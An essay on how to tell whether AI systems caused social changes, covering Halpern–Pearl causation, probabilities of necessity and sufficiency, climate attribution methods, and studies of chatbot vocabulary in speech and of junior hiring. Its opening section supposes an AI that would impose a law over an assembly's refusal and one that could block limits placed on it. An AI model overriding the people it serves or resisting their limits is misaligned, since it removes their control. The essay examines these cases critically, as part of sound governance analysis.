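The three cases below involve very different AIs, but the events are the same. The members vote for the law for their own reasons, and the AI does nothing.

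| The AI | Is the vote a Halpern–Pearl cause of the law? | Would the law have failed if the members had voted no? | Could the AI have overruled them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is unable to interfere | Yes | Yes | No |
| Is able to interfere but never would | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Would impose the law if they refused | Yes | No | Yes |

An auditor who asked only what caused the law would give the same answer in all three cases. To find the AI that would have imposed the law, the auditor has to apply the but-for test to the vote. The test wrongly implies that the vote did not cause the law, but it correctly shows that the members had no control over the result.

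A test of actual causation does not detect an AI that could interfere but never would. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that this kind of power makes people unfree even if nobody uses it. He calls it domination, meaning that one party can interfere in another's choices at will, without having to answer to the other's interests or opinions. His standard example is a slave with a kindly master. The master may never give an order, but the slave can do as he likes only as long as the master permits it. On this view, an assembly that passes its own laws under an all-powerful and well-behaved AI is in the slave's position, even if the AI causes none of those laws.

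Defenders of the rival view, that freedom is the absence of interference, reply that power reduces freedom only to the extent that its holder is likely to use it. On this view, the members lose no freedom if the AI will certainly never interfere. Such certainty may be more plausible for an AI with a fixed design than for a master who could lose his temper. But the members would need to know how the AI would behave in situations that have never come up, and its developer could replace it with a version that behaves differently.

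Pettit accepts a state that can coerce its citizens, provided that the citizens control how it does so. By that standard, a court that can strike down laws need not dominate anyone if a constitution limits its powers and people can amend the constitution. A similar rule for AI would restrict what the AI is able to do as well as what it does. It might let the assembly cut off the AI's access to the land registry and ensure that the AI can't override the cutoff. People would have to set such limits early, because an AI that could already stop any change could also block the limits.

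## What can be estimated for a whole society

The examples so far came with their equations, so we knew how member 5 would have voted without the AI's advice. In a real country, nobody can observe what legislators, employers and voters would have done otherwise. We can only estimate it, usually as a probability.

### Probabilities of necessity and sufficiency

Pearl defined three probabilities for this purpose, which Hannart, Pearl and colleagues (2015) explain to climate scientists in *Causal counterfactual theory for the attribution of weather and climate-related events*. Let X = 1 if an AI recommends a measure and Y = 1 if the measure passes. Y0 is the value of Y if we set X to 0, and Y1 is its value if we set X to 1.

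- The probability of necessity (PN) is P(Y0 = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1). Given that the AI recommended the measure and it passed, PN is the chance that it would have failed without the recommendation.
- The probability of sufficiency (PS) is P(Y1 = 1 | X = 0, Y = 0). Given that the AI was silent and the measure failed, PS is the chance that it would have passed with a recommendation.
- The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is P(Y0 = 0, Y1 = 1), the chance that the measure would pass with a recommendation and fail without one.

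Suppose 200 towns vote on whether to ban cars from their centres. An overseer picks 100 of them at random, and the AI recommends the ban only to those towns.

| Towns | Ban passes | Ban fails |
|---|---|---|
| 100 with the recommendation | 90 | 10 |
| 100 without it | 60 | 40 |

Because the overseer drew lots to decide which towns got the recommendation, about 60 of the advised towns would have passed the ban anyway. If the recommendation never turns a town against the ban, the other 30 passed it because of the recommendation, so PN is 30/90, or 1/3, by the same reasoning as for Joe's insecticide. Of the 40 unadvised towns that rejected the ban, 30 would have passed it with a recommendation, so PS is 30/40, or 3/4. PNS is 30/100. The AI's recommendation would therefore usually get the ban passed in a town that would otherwise reject it, but any particular ban passed in an advised town would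 probably have passed without it.

If the recommendation can also deter towns, the same totals are consistent with other values of PN and PS. For example, the AI may have persuaded 40 towns and deterred 10, in which case PN would be 4/9 and PS would be 1.

Hannart and colleagues illustrate the difference between PN and PS with a man who fires a gun in a place that looks deserted and hits somebody a kilometre away. PN is close to 1, because the victim would have been unharmed if he hadn't fired. PS is close to 0, because a light gust of wind could have saved the victim. A court cares about PN, which has to exceed 1/2 in a civil case. A policymaker cares more about PS, because they want the policy to work. An auditor who asks whether an AI caused an existing law cares about PN, as a court does.

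### How climate scientists do it

Climate science has the most developed practice of separating human causes of large changes from other causes. To find out how far greenhouse gas emissions were responsible for a heatwave, researchers first define the event, for instance as a summer in which the average temperature exceeds some threshold. They run a climate model many times under the conditions that people have actually created and count how often the event occurs, which gives a probability p1. They then run it again without the emissions, which gives p0. The fraction of attributable risk is

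1 − p0/p1

In the towns, this is 1 − 0.6/0.9, or 1/3, the same as PN. The two are equal as long as the cause never prevents the event and nothing else influences both the cause and the event.

Stott and colleagues used this method in 2004 to conclude that human influence was very likely responsible for over half the risk of European summers more than 1.6°C above normal. Some climate scientists object that every weather event has many causes, so nobody can attribute a single event to emissions. Hannart and colleagues answer that this objection is hard to assess without a definition of "cause". If we define it through PN and PS, an event can have many causes, each with its own probabilities. Suppose that emissions raised the yearly chance of a certain heatwave from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. If the heatwave then occurs, PN is 90% and PS is only about 0.9%, which means the emissions were very likely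 needed for the heatwave but far from enough to guarantee it that year.

Researchers have since extended the method. *Probabilities of causation of climate changes* (Hannart and Naveau, 2017) applies it to changes observed over several decades, which resemble a lasting change in society more than a heatwave does. *DADA* (Hannart, Carrassi and colleagues) proposes attributing events in near-real time, using calculations that forecasters already run every day. According to *Pathways and pitfalls in extreme event attribution* (2021), climate change is now so strong that researchers can often compare the models' results with measured trends.

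The method works because the models rest on physics and researchers can run them as often as they like. Emissions are also an external input to these models, so researchers can remove them without changing anything else. Nobody has a comparable model of a society. AI also doesn't enter a society from outside. A firm may adopt AI because it is already short of money, and the shortage also affects whom it hires. Unlike heatwaves, people also react to forecasts about themselves.

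Social scientists therefore have to use data to estimate what society would have been like without AI. Two recent attempts, one on speech and one on jobs, show how much can be estimated this way.

### Chatbot words in human speech

Early versions of ChatGPT used certain words, such as "delve", much more than people did. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) investigated whether people had picked up these words. They studied unscripted speech because a writer can paste in a chatbot's words without adopting them. The revised version uses 824,634 podcast episodes, from 2017 to April 2026, that software classified as spontaneous conversation.

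To identify ChatGPT's preferred words, the researchers had OpenAI's models edit texts by human authors and compared word frequencies before and after. For each preferred word, they then built a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of words that ChatGPT did not favour and whose use had followed a similar trend before its release in November 2022. They used the mix's later trend to estimate how the word's use would have changed without ChatGPT. The table compares the actual use of "delve" with this estimate.

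| Podcasts | 13 to 18 months after release | More recently |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Sample from all categories | +9% | −35% |

In sports podcasts, "delve" became slightly less common. The science and technology result is the best supported, with a 95% confidence interval from 22% to 63%. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common in these podcasts relative to their controls, 13 of them clearly. Some, such as "meticulous" and "showcase", have stayed common.

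To test whether ChatGPT merely reflected an existing fashion for these words, Yakura and colleagues treated each of 28 earlier dates as its release date. On average, use of the favoured words didn't accelerate after any of them. They also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot secretly instructed to use one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, participants described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the other word 23% of the time. Only 15 had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

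In *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (2024), Geng, Chen and colleagues found a similar rise in words such as "significant" in talks at machine-learning conferences. But academic speakers often read from prepared text, so this is weaker evidence about spontaneous speech.

The podcast estimate has weaknesses too. If ChatGPT also affected the comparison words, the synthetic control no longer represents a world without it. Podcast hosts are not typical speakers, and the experiment lasted a single session. The main analysis covers only the first 18 months, when one company's models dominated. Now that people use chatbots from many companies, tracing a word to any one of them is harder.

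The later fall of "delve" is harder to attribute than its rise, because two explanations fit the timing. People may have dropped the word to avoid sounding like a chatbot, after newspapers and social media made it known as a sign of AI writing. That would be a human reaction against AI. Or people may have dropped it because OpenAI's newer models used it less and they heard it less often from ChatGPT, which would be more of the AI's influence.

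### Jobs for young workers

Employment is a harder case because generative AI arrived soon after a pandemic, a rise in interest rates and a shift to working from home. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, use ADP payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month. They sort occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could take over. From November 2022 to June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89/1.10 is about 0.81). Older workers had no comparable gap. The gap among young workers came from less hiring, with no sign that more of them were losing or leaving jobs.

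This comparison uses less exposed occupations to estimate what would have happened in more exposed ones without AI, so it fails if the two groups differ in other ways that affect young workers' employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked several such differences. The next table shows how young workers' employment changed in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth, in a set of firms with records back to 2018.

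| What they adjusted for | Relative change |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points |
| Remote work | −15 points |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9 points |
| All three | −8 points (could be chance) |

Adjusting for education lowers the estimate the most. The pandemic may have harmed graduates' prospects for reasons unrelated to AI, in which case the smaller figure is better. But AI may be replacing the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect. The data don't show which explanation is right.

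There are other reasons for caution. The exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic, and about 13 points of their later 30-point relative decline only reversed that boom. For 2022 to 2024, a national survey shows a gap of about 2 points, compared with 13 in the payroll data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early indicators and say they have not estimated what AI caused.

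In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) attribute much of the decline to remote work. Managers find it harder to supervise and train beginners from a distance, which makes beginners less attractive to hire. The occupations most exposed to AI are largely the ones that people can do from home (rank correlation 0.77), so a study that measures only one of these factors can pick up the effect of the other. Lambert and Schindler analysed 243 million hires and 407 million job advertisements from the US, the UK, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. The table shows how the junior share of new hires changed, in percentage points, for each standard deviation of exposure.

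| Exposure to | Estimated separately | Estimated together |
|---|---|---|
| Remote work | −1.69 | −1.42 |
| Generative AI | −1.34 | −0.41 |

They also found that firms that had advertised remote work in 2021 and 2022 later hired a smaller share of juniors than similar firms that had not. They had no equivalent measure of which firms used AI, so this test could support only one of the two explanations. They do not claim to have ruled out large effects of AI on employment, since they studied only the balance between junior and senior hiring up to 2025.

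Federal Reserve research reported by Fortune (2026) also points to remote work. It found that the whole rise in relative youth unemployment occurred in fields where people can work remotely. But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied Lambert and Schindler's method to the payroll data as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of hires after they accounted for remote work. They think the disagreement comes mainly from the data. Lambert and Schindler used online profiles and inferred seniority from job titles and work histories, while the payroll records give workers' ages.

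The two explanations may both be true. In Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, the economist David Deming notes that junior hiring began to fall in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. He suggests that remote work broke junior jobs into routine pieces that AI could then take over. If so, a lost job might have survived if either remote work or AI had been absent, which would make both of them but-for causes. Part of what Lambert and Schindler measure as the effect of remote work would then have happened through AI. On either explanation, employers decided whom to hire, so a better estimate of AI's effect would still leave open whether people initiated the change.

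### From an average to a particular change

Suppose the estimate for "delve" is exactly right, and science and technology podcasts used the word 44% more than they would have without ChatGPT. If ChatGPT led nobody to avoid the word during those months, about 31% of the episodes containing "delve" did so because of ChatGPT (0.44/1.44), but we can't tell which ones. If an overseer applied the civil courts' standard to each episode, knowing nothing else about it, PN would always be 31% and ChatGPT would never count as the cause, even though it would have caused nearly a third of them.

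Even a perfect experiment can provide no evidence about whether an AI caused a particular town's decision. In two hypothetical countries, an AI recommends the car ban to half of the towns, chosen at random. In both countries, half of the advised towns and half of the unadvised towns pass the ban, so the average effect is zero.

- In the first country, half the towns would pass the ban whatever the AI did, and the other half never would. The AI caused none of the bans.
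- In the second, half the towns do what the AI recommends, and the other half distrust it and pass the ban only if the AI has not recommended it. Every ban in an advised town depended on the recommendation.

PN is 0 in the first country and 1 in the second, but the experiment gives the same results in both. More information about each town, such as a poll taken before the AI spoke, could help. But researchers would still have to infer what a town would have done from what similar towns did. For a country's only inheritance law, there may be no similar cases to learn from.

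Knowing PN exactly would not settle every dispute either, because PN is the but-for test with a probability attached. In the example of the two drafts, PN for the AI's draft is 0, since the commission would have tabled the same text anyway. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* describes a bank that checks men's credit scores and refuses everyone else a loan outright. The bank rejects Alice, who has bad credit. The paper points out that Pearl's probabilities assign her credit score about as much responsibility as her gender, though the bank never checked her score. The Halpern–Pearl definition avoids this by holding fixed that she never failed a credit check. If she had been a man who had not failed one, she would have got the loan, so her gender is the cause.

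### The cost of the calculation

Holding facts fixed makes the calculation much longer because there are so many combinations of facts to check. If a model has 50 facts that we might hold fixed, they form about 1.1 quadrillion sets, and a computer checking a million sets a second would take about 36 years. Reyd and colleagues cite proofs that deciding whether an event is a Halpern–Pearl cause is NP-complete, and that computing degrees of responsibility can be too.

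Approximate methods avoid most of this work. The main algorithm of Reyd and colleagues first changes one variable at a time, then adds further changes only to those that came closest to preventing the outcome. The user can set how wide the search is, and a narrower search runs faster. If the user knows which variables affect which, a second algorithm splits the problem into smaller ones, and Reyd and colleagues prove that this split preserves the full set of causes. Their methods can handle chance and variables with more than two values. But they tested the methods on artificial systems, and for each new problem somebody has to supply a rule for judging how close the outcome came to not happening.

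*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* uses random sampling instead of searching for one set of facts that reveals a cause. Its method draws many sets at random and averages the results to give a score rather than a yes or no. Under stated conditions, the exact score is positive if and only if the event is a Halpern–Pearl cause. The method matched the exact verdicts in all ten of the paper's checks on artificial models, and it kept working on models too large for an exact search. Sampling can still miss a cause that only a rare combination of facts reveals, and in the worst case finding that cause takes as long as checking every combination.

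For a whole society, the lack of a trusted model is a much greater obstacle than the length of the calculation.

### What greater intelligence could change

A very powerful AI could remove some of these obstacles. It could search large models faster, think of rival explanations that people had missed, and predict individual legislators better than any pollster. It could also keep a full record of what it told whom, whereas Lambert and Schindler couldn't observe which firms used AI. With people's consent, it could withhold its advice from towns chosen at random, which would give researchers a real comparison group. The comparison would still be imperfect, because people in advised towns talk to people in the others.

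The two countries with the car ban produce the same data, so even the most intelligent observer couldn't use those data to tell them apart. Hannart and colleagues make a similar point more generally: several causal models can fit the same observations, and telling them apart may take an experiment. For a whole country, that experiment would mean rerunning the last thirty years without AI, which nobody can do. A detailed enough simulation might come close, but people would have to trust it in the cases they could never check. If the AI under investigation had built the simulation, they would be relying on it to judge its own influence.

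Before there is anything to estimate, people have to decide whether "without the AI" means the AI goes silent today or was never built, how much earlier a change must come to count as a different change, and which behaviour to treat as normal. Better forecasting would not settle these questions, because the answers aren't facts about the world. Climate scientists similarly choose a temperature threshold before they run their models.

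The evidence may also get worse with time. Yakura and colleagues could estimate the course of "delve" because they had years of recordings from before ChatGPT. There will be no such record for a custom that develops after everybody has started using AI, and greater intelligence could not supply one. A society could preserve some basis for comparison by keeping certain towns, schools or offices free of AI advice, if enough people were willing to live and work that way.
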